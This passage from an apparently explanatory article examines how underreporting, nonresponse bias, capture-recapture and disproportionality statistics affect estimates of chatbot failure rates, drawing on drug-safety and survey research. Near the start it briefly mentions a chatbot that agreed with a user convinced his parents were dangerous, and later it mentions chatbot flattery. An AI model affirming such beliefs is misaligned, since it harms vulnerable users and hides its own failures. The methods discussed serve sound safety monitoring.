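Toxic epidermal necrolysis is one of the severe skin reactions in the last row, so severity cannot explain why one hospital reported 72 percent of them and Canada as a whole at most about 10 percent. The difference probably arises in the later steps. A single hospital can make reporting part of its routine, and in the Australian study of antimicrobial drugs the reports went to the hospitals' own systems, which takes a doctor less effort than writing to a national agency. RotaShield's label had also asked doctors to report bowel obstruction.

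Severity therefore seems to raise the reporting rate mainly when someone recognises the harm and knows where to report it. A serious chatbot failure can also make the user less likely to recognise it. Someone who, like the Utah mother's son, was convinced that his parents were dangerous would have no reason to complain about a chatbot that agreed.

### A statistics tutor that made mistakes

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how often people catch a chatbot's mistakes, which studies of drugs can't show. The researchers built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was studying. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the main figures.

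The 177 participants were college students and adult learners. They worked through practice problems in an environment like an online course and used the chatbot as they chose. They also had an online textbook and search engines, so they could check its answers. The researchers asked them to report any problem with an answer, put a report button under every answer and paid a small bonus for reporting problems. On average, learners had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error.

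Participants who encountered the errors did much worse on the practice problems, getting 25 to 30 percent right on average, compared with 60 to 66 percent in a group whose chatbot made no planted errors. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' confidence in their own ability. The study was a quasi-experiment, which gives researchers less control over who gets which treatment than a randomised trial does, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the groups. Those differences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points. A developer who looked only at the report button would have learned of about one error in seven, while the test scores made it immediately clear that something was wrong.

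The button and the bonus removed most of what stops people from reporting in ordinary life, so participants must have missed most of the errors or failed to recognise them as the chatbot's. The 15 percent is therefore a rough estimate of the share of errors that users both notice and recognise as the chatbot's. If users equally good at spotting errors reported 5 percent of those they recognised, they would report less than 1 percent of all errors.

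Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already believed. That strategy fails beginners, who may have no belief about the topic or a wrong one. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, and its confident tone encouraged that assumption. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

Someone who knows statistics would surely have caught more. In a randomised trial of AI feedback, Steinbach (2025) found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Learners still made progress when all the feedback was wrong, apparently because they noticed the errors and spent more time on the feedback. People may find it easier to distrust a tutor that is always wrong than one that is usually right. A programmer whose code crashes or a clinician who checks an AI tool's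 draft notes is also much better able to notice errors than a beginner in statistics.

Still, people often ask chatbots about subjects in which they are novices, even if they are experts in others. No researcher asks ordinary users to look for mistakes or pays them a bonus for finding one. But a person acting on tax or medical advice has more at stake than a volunteer doing practice problems, and may check more carefully. The 15 percent figure best describes beginners who have been told to watch for errors. Beginners who haven't been told to do so would probably do worse, and the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

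The design of the chatbot also affects how many errors people catch. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested shorter answers and answers that always expressed uncertainty. Learners who got shorter answers were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy, although they consulted other resources no more often. Always expressing uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. A warning on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong, and Li and colleagues suggest making such signals more credible.

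A developer that shortens its chatbot's answers may receive more error reports because users notice more of the errors, even if the model makes the same number of mistakes.

### Four ways to measure the reporting rate

**Planted errors.** A researcher who plants errors, as in the statistics tutor, knows exactly how many failures there were. If 200 users each meet one planted error and 30 of them report it, the reporting rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 20 percent. The developer could then divide the number of reports about natural failures by 0.15 to estimate how many occurred. This works only if users notice and report natural failures as readily as planted ones, and researchers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A developer also can't responsibly plant false medical advice in a live product, so it has to use volunteers, who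 know they are in a study and may look harder for mistakes.

**Active surveillance.** The Canadian and eye drop studies compared voluntary reports with a count from another source. A chatbot developer could do the same by reviewing a random sample of its conversation logs. Suppose reviewers find failures in 50 of 10,000 sampled conversations, and users had 10 million conversations that month. That implies about 50,000 conversations with a failure. If 250 of those led to a report, the reporting rate is about 0.5 percent.

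That rate depends heavily on what the reviewers count as a failure. If they also count answers that were merely unhelpful, they might find 500 failures in the sample, and the same 250 reports would give a rate of 0.05 percent. The phone calls about eye drops have the same problem, because they included every mild irritation.

Reviewers can also miss failures. Potts and Sudhof compared the labels of two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When the models read the transcripts, they agreed in 86 percent of cases on whether and how a conversation had failed. Agreement rose to 94 percent when they worked only from a list of signals that AI models had already tagged in each conversation. The shared list probably explains part of the increase, and two models that agree can still make the same mistake. If reviewers miss the same subtle failures that users miss, they will count mainly the more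 noticeable ones and overestimate the share of failures that users report.

When several people report the same incident, researchers can sometimes estimate the reporting rate from the reports alone. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) did this in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, using residents' requests to city agencies in New York and Chicago. If a neighbourhood sends in few reports of fallen trees, either few trees fell or few people reported them. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, so the number of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how readily people report such a tree.

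The method assumes that people report an existing incident independently of each other and at a constant average rate, λ (a Poisson process). The estimate is

λ = number of repeat reports / total time observed after the first reports

Suppose a city watches 100 fallen branches for ten days each after the first report, and receives 50 repeat reports. That is 50 reports in 1,000 branch-days, so the rate λ is 0.05 reports per branch per day, and the average wait for a first report is 1/λ, or 20 days. The probability that nobody reports an incident lasting T days is e^(−λT). For a branch that lies there for 30 days, this is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent, so 78 percent of such branches would be reported.

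Liu and colleagues analyzed 223,416 requests about New York street trees from 2017 to 2020, supplied by the city's parks department. They estimated that in Manhattan the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition came after 2.2 days on average, while the first report of a typical problem with roots, sewers or pavements came after 111 days. Both delays were about twice as long in Queens. Residents reported hazards at about 3.3 times the rate at which they reported illegal damage to trees, so here too they reported the more dangerous problems faster.

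Tropical Storm Isaias allowed a test of the method because the time of the damage was known. When it hit New York on 4 August 2020, the department received 15,266 requests that day instead of its usual 200 or so. Liu and colleagues sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, and the groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore fairly good for comparing types of incident but much less useful for estimating the delay for a particular tree. The fitted model also classed about two-thirds of incidents as unable to attract a second report, perhaps because they were personal requests or because an official had marked the spot. For those incidents, a lack of repeat reports is not evidence of how readily people report.

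Liu and colleagues note that the method works mainly for public incidents and does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. Most chatbot failures are private, since only one person sees the answer. The method suits faults that many users encounter separately, such as a broken feature, and Liu and colleagues mention software bugs as a possible application. Even then, the reports must be independent. If users post about a chatbot's flattery because they saw other people's screenshots, the number of repeat reports partly reflects how far the screenshots spread.

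**Capture-recapture.** Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have tags. Two lists of failures can take the place of the two catches. If the lists contain n1 and n2 failures and m appear on both, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose a developer has 200 failures from its in-product reports and 150 from public posts, with 30 on both lists. The in-product reports include 30 of the 150 failures in the posts, or 20 percent. If they include the same share of all failures, then 200 is 20 percent of the total, N, so N is 1,000. The two lists contain 320 different failures, so 680 are on neither.

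A calculation of this kind produced the estimate that VAERS received reports of about half of the bowel obstructions after the RotaShield vaccine. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) linked VAERS reports with cases from two other studies in the same 19 states and seven months. The researchers matched infants by birth date, sex, state and the dates of vaccination and diagnosis. They found 84 cases and 35 matches, and estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47 percent of all cases.

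The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. User reports easily break this condition. If people who press the report button are also more likely to post online, the overlap might be 60 instead of 30, and the estimate would fall to 500 although the number of failures had not changed. The estimate would rise to 2,000 if the overlap were only 15, which might happen if users who get a helpful reply from the company then don't post. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because independence can't be tested with only two.

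Failures that users can't see cause a more serious problem. Suppose 1,000 failures are noticeable, and the two lists independently include 20 and 15 percent of them. The lists will have 200 and 150 entries, with about 30 in common, and the formula correctly gives 1,000. If there are also 9,000 failures that no user could notice, neither list changes, so the estimate is still 1,000 when the true total is 10,000. Adding a third list of user complaints would not help. At least one list has to come from another source, such as a review of logs, that can find the failures users miss.

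More elaborate versions of the method can correct for some kinds of dependence. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye and colleagues (2016) tested five versions on simulated outbreaks of 5,000 cases, which three surveillance systems detected in different ways. In some simulations, one system passed cases on to another, much as a company's support staff might forward a complaint to its safety team. Every version was biased in at least one simulation. In the most complex simulation, the versions that allowed one detection to affect the next came within 20 to 30 percent of the true total. Braeye and colleagues still encourage epidemiologists to use capture-recapture if they first study how their sources depend on each other, although earlier reviewers had called the method an "act of faith".

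Researchers must also recognise when the same case appears on both lists. Mittmann and colleagues tried to match Canada's 25 reports of toxic epidermal necrolysis with the 250 burn centre patients and found only three possible matches. The formula would then give 25 × 250 / 3, or about 2,100 cases, three times the estimate from hospital records. The researchers may have missed some matches because the reports were often incomplete, and about a third gave no location. Each missed match makes the estimate larger. Anonymous complaints about chatbots would be even harder to match. If a user complains to the FTC and also posts on Reddit under a made-up name, a researcher who sees only the redacted complaint and the post will probably count two failures.

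## Who reports, and how far does that distort the picture?

If users rate only one conversation in 200, the ratings can still give an accurate failure rate, provided users rate failures as often as everything else. A low response rate just leaves the developer with less data. The data become misleading when people who respond differ from people who don't on what the developer wants to measure. Survey statisticians call the resulting error nonresponse bias.

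### A formula for the bias

Let y be 1 if a conversation contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the chance that the user rates it. The average of y among the rated conversations will then differ from the true average by about

bias = Cov(p, y) / mean(p)

Cov(p, y), the covariance of p and y, is positive when users are more likely to rate failures than other conversations, and zero when they are equally likely to rate both.

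Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 2 percent of them fail. Users rate 3 percent of the failures and 0.5 percent of the other conversations. The developer receives 600 ratings of failures and 4,900 of other conversations, so failures make up 10.9 percent of the 5,500 ratings. The formula gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance is the share of failures times the share of non-failures times the difference between the two rating rates, which is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.025 = 0.00049. Dividing by the overall rating rate of 0.0055 gives a bias of 8.9 percentage points, which added to the true failure rate of 2 percent gives 10.9 percent.

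A more visible button might double both rating rates, to 6 percent for failures and 1 percent for other conversations. The developer would then have 11,000 ratings, and failures would still make up 10.9 percent of them. The bias arises because users are six times as likely to rate a failure as any other conversation, which turns true odds of 2 to 98 into apparent odds of 12 to 98. If users rated every kind of conversation 0.5 percent of the time, failures would make up the correct 2 percent of ratings on average. If they rated 90 percent of failures and 45 percent of other conversations, the response rate would be 46 percent, but failures would make up 3.9 percent of ratings, nearly double their true share.

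Surveys of people also show that the response rate is a poor guide to bias. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) compiled the results of 59 specialised studies and found very little correlation between the two, according to the US National Academies. Survey organisations therefore can't count on removing bias by spending more on getting replies. The formula helps explain why. The same people can be typical on one question and unusual on another, because p stays the same while y changes. The ratings in the example greatly overstate failures but might give the right share of conversations in Spanish.

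A very high response rate limits the distortion. If users rated 99 percent of conversations, the missing 1 percent could shift the failure rate by at most one percentage point. Users rate such a small share of chatbot conversations that the unrated ones could shift it by much more.

### How much are 5,500 ratings worth?

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the same error as a product of three terms:

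error = correlation × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The correlation is between whether a conversation failed and whether it received a rating. The share of conversations with a rating is f, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is larger when outcomes vary more between conversations. In the example, f is 0.0055, σ is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 and the correlation is about 0.047. Multiplying the three terms gives the 8.9 points again.

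A correlation of 0.047 would look negligible in most research. Meng shows how much it matters by asking how large a simple random sample would have the same average squared error. The answer is approximately

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × correlation²)

By this measure, the 5,500 ratings are equivalent to about 2.5 randomly chosen conversations. A sample of two or three conversations would usually contain no failures, and the resulting estimate of zero would be closer to the truth than the 10.9 percent from the ratings. Such a small sample is as inaccurate as the ratings on average only because it occasionally includes a failure and then gives a rate that is far too high.

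The usual margin of error does not account for this distortion. For 5,500 ratings it would be about 0.8 points either way, so the developer would report a failure rate between 10.1 and 11.7 percent. With ten times as many conversations and the same rating habits, the margin would shrink to less than 0.3 points around the same wrong figure. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

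Random sampling avoids the problem by keeping the correlation small, typically about 0.001 in a population of a million. The correlation is rarely that small when people decide for themselves whether to respond. Using polling data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. If 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, had stated their preference with that correlation, the result would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

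Nobody can calculate the correlation from the ratings alone, because the data includes no unrated conversations for comparison. Meng could estimate it only because the election revealed the true vote. A chatbot developer can get a similar benchmark by reviewing a random sample of conversations. If reviewers read 500 and find ten failures, the failure rate is probably between 1 and 4 percent, a much better estimate than the 5,500 ratings could give. The ratings are still more useful for collecting examples, since they would lead reviewers to 600 failures instead of ten.

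### Large surveys that missed the vaccination rate

The CDC's count of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine provided another rare benchmark. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys. One survey invited people through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey received about 75,000 in each two-week round, and a panel run by the polling company Ipsos and the news outlet Axios received only about 1,000 per round.

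By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14, while the small panel was off by about four. The panel's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate, based on a quarter of a million responses a week, was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten adults. The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5 percent, the Facebook survey was still at least 14 points too high.

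The panel's advantage came mostly from how Ipsos recruited people. It contacted them by post from a list of addresses, and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none at home. The Facebook survey could reach only active Facebook users, and the Census Bureau could reach only households for which it had an email address or mobile number. Small size alone didn't make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the benchmark.

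The two large surveys got the trend wrong as well as the level. They were only a few percentage points too high in January 2021, but their errors grew as vaccination spread, so both exaggerated how fast uptake was rising.

Surveys elsewhere were also inaccurate. In India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, while one with a median of 2,700 overestimated it by 14, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 German surveys differed significantly from the official rate, and 24 of those were too high. But seven of the eight earliest surveys were too low, with a median error of only 2.6 points. The size and direction of the bias changed within months, so a correction that worked in the spring of 2021 could have made the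 results worse by autumn. A developer that measures how readily users rate failures would likewise have to keep repeating the measurement.

### When weighting helps

Weighting means counting some responses more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. It works if, within each group, the outcome being measured doesn't affect whether people respond.

Suppose that 200,000 of the chatbot's million conversations are about programming and 6 percent of those fail, while 1 percent of the other 800,000 fail. The overall failure rate is still 2 percent. This time, programmers rate 2 percent of their conversations and everyone else rates 0.25 percent, whether or not the answer was good. The developer gets 4,000 programming ratings, 240 of them for failures, and 2,000 other ratings, 20 of them for failures. The failure rate across all 6,000 ratings is 4.3 percent.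 If the developer gives the programming ratings 20 percent of the weight, to match programming's share of conversations, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%, the true rate.

Weighting fails when a failure makes people more likely to respond. Suppose instead that users in both groups rate 3 percent of failures and 0.5 percent of other conversations, as in the first example. Failures then make up 27.7 percent of the programming ratings and 5.7 percent of the other ratings, and the same weights give an overall estimate of 10.1 percent. This is barely better than the unweighted 10.9 percent, because users within each group are still six times as likely to rate a failure as any other conversation.

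The vaccine surveys had several of these problems. The Facebook survey was weighted by age and gender but not education, so it still underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. That explains part of the error. But the Census survey was weighted by education and race, and it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May.

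A developer can't tell from the ratings alone which situation it is in. Each row below describes a chatbot with a million conversations. If users give a thumbs-down to every failure they rate and a thumbs-up to every other conversation they rate, all four chatbots would receive the same 600 thumbs-down and 4,900 thumbs-up.

| Actual failure rate | Share of failures that users rate | Share of other conversations that users rate |
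|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 10% | 0.49% |
| 2% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 10.9% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 0.61% |

The developer knows how many ratings it received and how many were positive. It doesn't know the failure rate, how often satisfied users rate or how often dissatisfied users rate. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes this as two equations with three unknowns. Sorting the conversations into topics doesn't help, because each new topic adds two equations and three unknowns.

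Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, propose to fill the gap with an assumption about how people use rating buttons. They tested it on a public collection of answers scored by GPT-4, counting about 62 percent as good. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to rate a bad answer as a good one, and only 26 percent of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting by topic raised the estimate to 36 percent, with a narrow interval of 33 to 40 percent that missed the true 62 percent. When they also assumed that dissatisfied users are roughly two and a half times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the estimate rose to 55 percent, with an interval of 38 to 72 percent. In 50 repetitions, that interval always contained the true value, while the interval from topic weighting alone never did.

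The test favored the method by assuming that satisfied users typically rate about 7 percent of answers, the middle of the range from which the simulation drew its rates. When the simulated users rated good and bad answers equally often, the corrected estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the unadjusted ratings. An interval 34 points wide is also of little use to a developer trying to tell whether a new version is slightly worse.

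A real developer would have to assume how often dissatisfied users rate answers compared with satisfied ones. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating this from the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, provisionally guessing that about half of all answers are satisfactory. They argue that the exact guess matters little if the true share is between 30 and 70 percent. But it matters a great deal for a chatbot that fails 2 percent of the time. The running example has about eight thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so their method would imply that dissatisfied users rate only an eighth as often as satisfied ones, when they actually rate six times as often. Reviewing randomly chosen conversations would let the developer measure the share of satisfactory answers instead of guessing it.

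### One hospital's comments on an AI scribe

Real reports can also depend heavily on a few people. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments made at a large US hospital system between June 2024 and October 2025 about Abridge's AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments. Doctors chose whether to use the tool and could type a comment about the notes from any appointment.

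The data covered 50,123 appointments and 470 physicians. Physicians commented on 467 appointments, or 0.93 percent. All of the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151, nearly a third of the total.

The researchers used software to group comments with similar content. They set aside 77 that had nothing to do with safety, such as praise and sentence fragments, and grouped the remaining 390 again. In the largest group, 72 comments about medicines, doctors reported misspelled drug names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for gradually changing a dose. In the second largest, 67 comments about sleep medicine, doctors complained that the scribe left out symptoms of sleep disorders or the phone number of the sleep centre.

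Dai, Huang and colleagues write that the group of sleep medicine comments appears to reflect one sleep specialist who left many comments, so these totals alone are weak evidence that the scribe had particular trouble with sleep medicine. They don't say whether this was also the person who wrote 151 comments. The specialist may have had an unusually poor experience, or may have reported problems that other doctors fixed without comment. The first sorting of the comments also found 22 that praised the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome", which suggests that at least one person was reading very closely.

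The researchers tried to reduce the influence of heavy users by keeping at most ten comments from each physician. This limit affected five people, but a sleep medicine group still appeared, with 13 of the 101 remaining comments. This is partly because the researchers kept the ten comments closest in meaning to each heavy user's average comment, so a specialist who mostly wrote about sleep would still have ten typical comments about sleep.

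Because each physician could write at most ten comments, the group of 13 must include comments from at least two physicians. The second may have written only a few, and software that groups short comments can misplace some of them. Still, the sleep problems probably weren't one doctor's complaint alone. Counting the physicians who raised each problem would give a better idea of how widespread it was than counting comments, though it would still leave out the 415 who wrote nothing.

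Dai, Huang and colleagues conclude that safety problems exist in real use of the scribe, but don't estimate how common or serious they are. They also warn against taking a lack of reports as a sign of satisfaction, because a doctor can correct a wrong dose in the draft without reporting it.

The hospital system also sent a survey to everyone who used an AI scribe, and 279 physicians answered its open questions. Most used other companies' products, but they raised similar complaints about invented findings, missing information and confusion over who had spoken. Unlike most of the comments, many of their answers also described benefits, such as fewer typing mistakes and more attention for the patient. Surveying every user brought in more doctors who saw benefits, although they too chose whether to reply.

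### Which experiences lead people to respond?

The clearest evidence about chatbots concerns which experiences lead people to respond. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed how 372 Google developers used a coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers pressed a thumbs button on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. An AI model classified the tone of their typed messages as negative in about 7 percent of turns and positive in 1 percent. The model's labels matched human reviewers' labels in three-quarters of a sample, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but complaints clearly outnumbered praise.

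The difference doesn't mean that the assistant usually did badly, because users have more to gain from complaining than from thanking it. A developer who types that the code still crashes, for example, may get a better answer. Liu and colleagues also found that negative feedback was common and positive feedback rare in later messages of the public chatbot conversations they labelled by hand.

Typed complaints overrepresent long struggles. Google developers' conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones. A third of all conversations had only one message from the user, which would include anyone who got a useless reply and closed the window. Nam and colleagues also left out people who had made ten or fewer requests, about half of all users, so developers who quickly gave up on the assistant are missing from the data.

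Morandi and Viswanathan say that people who press feedback buttons are mostly very satisfied or, more often, very dissatisfied. In their main real-world example, a product's ratings suggested that 34 percent of answers were good, while they put the true figure at 83 percent. But the 83 percent came from an earlier version of their own correction method, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap was.

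When users are more likely to rate very good and very bad conversations than ordinary ones, the average rating can be correct while the failure rate is distorted. Suppose that 10 percent of conversations are very bad, 80 percent are ordinary and 10 percent are very good, and that users are ten times as likely to rate either extreme. The extremes balance, so the average is right, but about 36 percent of the ratings are for very bad conversations, more than three times the true share. A developer that tracks average satisfaction might see no problem with its data, while a safety team using the same ratings would greatly overestimate how often conversations go very badly.

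There is much less evidence about which people rate chatbots. Nam and colleagues measured how often developers pressed the buttons, but not how those who pressed them differed from those who didn't. In the experiment with the error-prone statistics tutor, non-native speakers and inexperienced users reported fewer errors. If a chatbot also gives such users worse answers, their conversations will contain more failures but produce fewer reports.

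Selection can also affect what researchers are able to study later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to look for changes over time, because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary conversations. The paper cautions that users may be more likely to rate exchanges that were notably helpful or problematic. Because unrated conversations are deleted sooner, a developer can check how unusual the rated ones are only while it still has both.

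## What can be learned by comparing reports with one another?

A developer can estimate how often its model fails by reviewing a random sample of conversations. Agencies and journalists who have only complaints can't do this, because they don't have the conversations or know how many there were. But they can compare the complaints with each other. If fabricated citations make up 6 percent of complaints about one model and 2 percent of complaints about others, the difference is worth investigating, regardless of how many people used each model. Drug regulators call this kind of comparison disproportionality analysis.

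Comparing reports with one another is useful because it doesn't require knowing how many people used a product. For example, a regulator can check whether stomach bleeding makes up a larger share of the reports about one painkiller than of those about another.

### Three measures from one table

Suppose an agency has 11,000 reports about a chatbot, 1,000 of them about its newest version. An analyst sorts all 11,000 into a two-by-two table. The numbers are invented.

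| | Fabricated citations | Other failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 60 | b = 940 | 1,000 |
| Older versions | c = 200 | d = 9,800 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of fabricated citations in the first row by their share in the second:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 6% / 2% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds in place of shares, so it compares fabricated citations with other failures and not with all reports:

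ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (60 × 9,800) / (940 × 200) = 3.13

The two are close whenever the failure makes up a small part of all reports. Scholl, van Hunsel and colleagues (2019), in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, give the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the ROR:

exp[ ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ]

The interval here runs from 2.33 to 4.21. Its width depends most on the smallest cell, cell a, whose 60 reports account for nearly three-quarters of the sum under the square root. With a tenth as many reports in every cell, the ROR would still be 3.13, but the interval would run from 1.2 to 8.0.

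The information component (IC) compares a with the number of reports expected if fabricated citations were equally common in both rows. They make up 260 of all 11,000 reports, so among 1,000 reports about the new version the expected number, E, is 1,000 × 260 / 11,000, or 23.6. The IC is the logarithm of the ratio to base 2:

IC = log₂(a / E) = log₂(60 / 23.6) = 1.34

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many. Analysts usually shrink the IC towards zero, commonly by adding half a report to both a and E. This barely changes the example, where the IC becomes 1.33, but it has a large effect on rare failures. A single report where the analyst expected 0.1 would have an IC of 3.3 without shrinkage and 1.3 with it. That is still about as high as the IC for the 60 citation reports, so analysts also look at the lower end of the IC's 95 percent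 interval, which is about 0.9 for the 60 reports and about −2.5 for the single report.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the most common thresholds. Analysts usually require at least three reports and one of the following: an ROR whose interval lies entirely above 1, an IC whose interval lies entirely above 0, or a PRR of at least 2 that also passes a chi-square test. The citation example meets all of them. These thresholds are conventions. *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) notes that the field has no agreed best method and that results vary substantially with the method chosen.

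### Which reporting habits cancel out

Now suppose that users of the new version are five times as likely to report any failure, perhaps because its report button is bigger. The agency receives 5,000 reports about it, of which 300 concern fabricated citations. That is still 6 percent, so the PRR stays at 3.0 and the ROR at 3.13, whereas a count of reports would have made the new version look five times worse.

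van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, worked out in general which kinds of underreporting cancel. In a simplified form, let v be how much more readily people report any failure of the new version, e how much more readily everyone reports fabricated citations than other failures, and k any extra tendency to report fabricated citations by the new version in particular. If A, B, C and D are the true numbers of failures behind the four cells, the expected reports are

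a = A·v·e·k, b = B·v, c = C·e, d = D

In the odds ratio ad/bc, v and e appear above and below the line and disappear:

ROR = k × (A × D) / (B × C)

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) therefore equals the odds ratio among the actual failures when k is 1. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) cancels v exactly but e only approximately. If everyone became twice as likely to report fabricated citations, the PRR would fall from 3.0 to 2.9.

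Van der Heijden and colleagues give hair loss as an example of k. Chemotherapy commonly causes it, but patients and doctors accept it as part of treatment and rarely report it. People taking terbinafine, which treats fungal nail infections, report it fairly often because they took the drug for a mostly cosmetic problem. The chatbot's developer might similarly advertise the new version as a research assistant with reliable sources. If its users then became about three times as likely to report a fabricated citation, and no more likely to report anything else, that alone would produce the ROR of 3.13. Publicity about one failure of one version has the same effect.

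The IC, by contrast, changes with v. When reports about the new version rise fivefold, its IC drops from 1.33 to 0.85. The new version now supplies a third of all reports, so its own fabricated citations raise the number the analyst expects. Van Holle and Bauchau (2014), in *The upper bound to the Relative Reporting Ratio*, point out that the IC assumes each product makes up a negligible part of the database. That may be reasonable for one drug among thousands, but a popular chatbot could easily supply half of all complaints about AI.

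### What a ratio of 3 leaves open

Even with equal reporting habits, a PRR of 3.0 doesn't show that the new version fabricates citations three times as often. The PRR uses reports of other failures as a substitute for the unknown amount of use, and the rate of those failures may have changed too. Suppose the new version has had 30 percent as much use as the older ones and fabricates citations exactly as often. It would produce 60 reports of fabricated citations, compared with 200 for the older versions. At the old rates, it would also produce 2,940 reports of other failures. If the developer has fixed about two-thirds of those failures, 940 reports are left, and the table is the same as before. The PRR therefore can't distinguish a version that has become worse at citations from one that has only become much better at everything else.

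The opposite case is more worrying for safety. If a new version failed twice as often in every category, every share would stay the same and every PRR would be 1.

Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, argue that analysts can reduce such problems by treating the reports as data for a case-control study and choosing the comparison reports carefully. For the chatbot, a sensible comparison might be complaints unrelated to the model, such as forgotten passwords. If users of the new version sent 150 of these and users of the older versions sent 500, the new version probably had about 30 percent as much use. The 60 reports of fabricated citations for the new version, against 200 for the older ones, are then what one would expect if nothing had changed, and the ratio is 1.0. This works only if the login page and people's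 willingness to complain about it stay the same.

### When unrelated reports move the ratio

A fault in the interface, such as a button that stops working, could bring in 1,000 extra reports about the new version. Fabricated citations would then make up 60 of 2,000 reports, or 3 percent, and the PRR would halve to 1.5. An analyst who follows up only on a PRR of 2 or more would stop investigating, although the model fabricates as many citations as before.

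Reports about other products can hide a problem too. Suppose one of the older versions was built for legal research and was notorious for inventing court cases, and it adds 800 reports to the older versions' total, half of them about fabricated citations. Fabricated citations then rise from 2 to 5.6 percent of the older versions' reports, and the PRR falls to 1.1. Drug safety researchers call this masking. Many unrelated complaints about the older versions would have the opposite effect. Ten thousand billing disputes, for example, would halve the percentage of the older versions' reports that concern fabricated citations and double the PRR.

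| Change to the example | PRR | ROR | IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.13 | 1.33 |
| New version's users report everything five times as often | 3.0 | 3.13 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 unrelated reports about the new version | 1.5 | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| 800 reports about an older legal version, half on fabricated citations | 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 billing disputes about older versions | 6.0 | 6.32 | 2.23 |

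The new version fabricates citations equally often in all five rows.

Masking has delayed the detection of patterns in real data. In *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) looked for rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, among users of the antidepressant venlafaxine. They used nearly 40 million reports from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. Cholesterol-lowering statins are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43 percent of the reports of it, which raises the expected number for every other drug. In 2003 VigiBase held 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine against an expected 23. After the researchers removed the statin cases, there were 14 against an expected 6. With the statin cases included, the excess didn't appear until 2010, seven years later.

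### Repeated reports and poor comparisons

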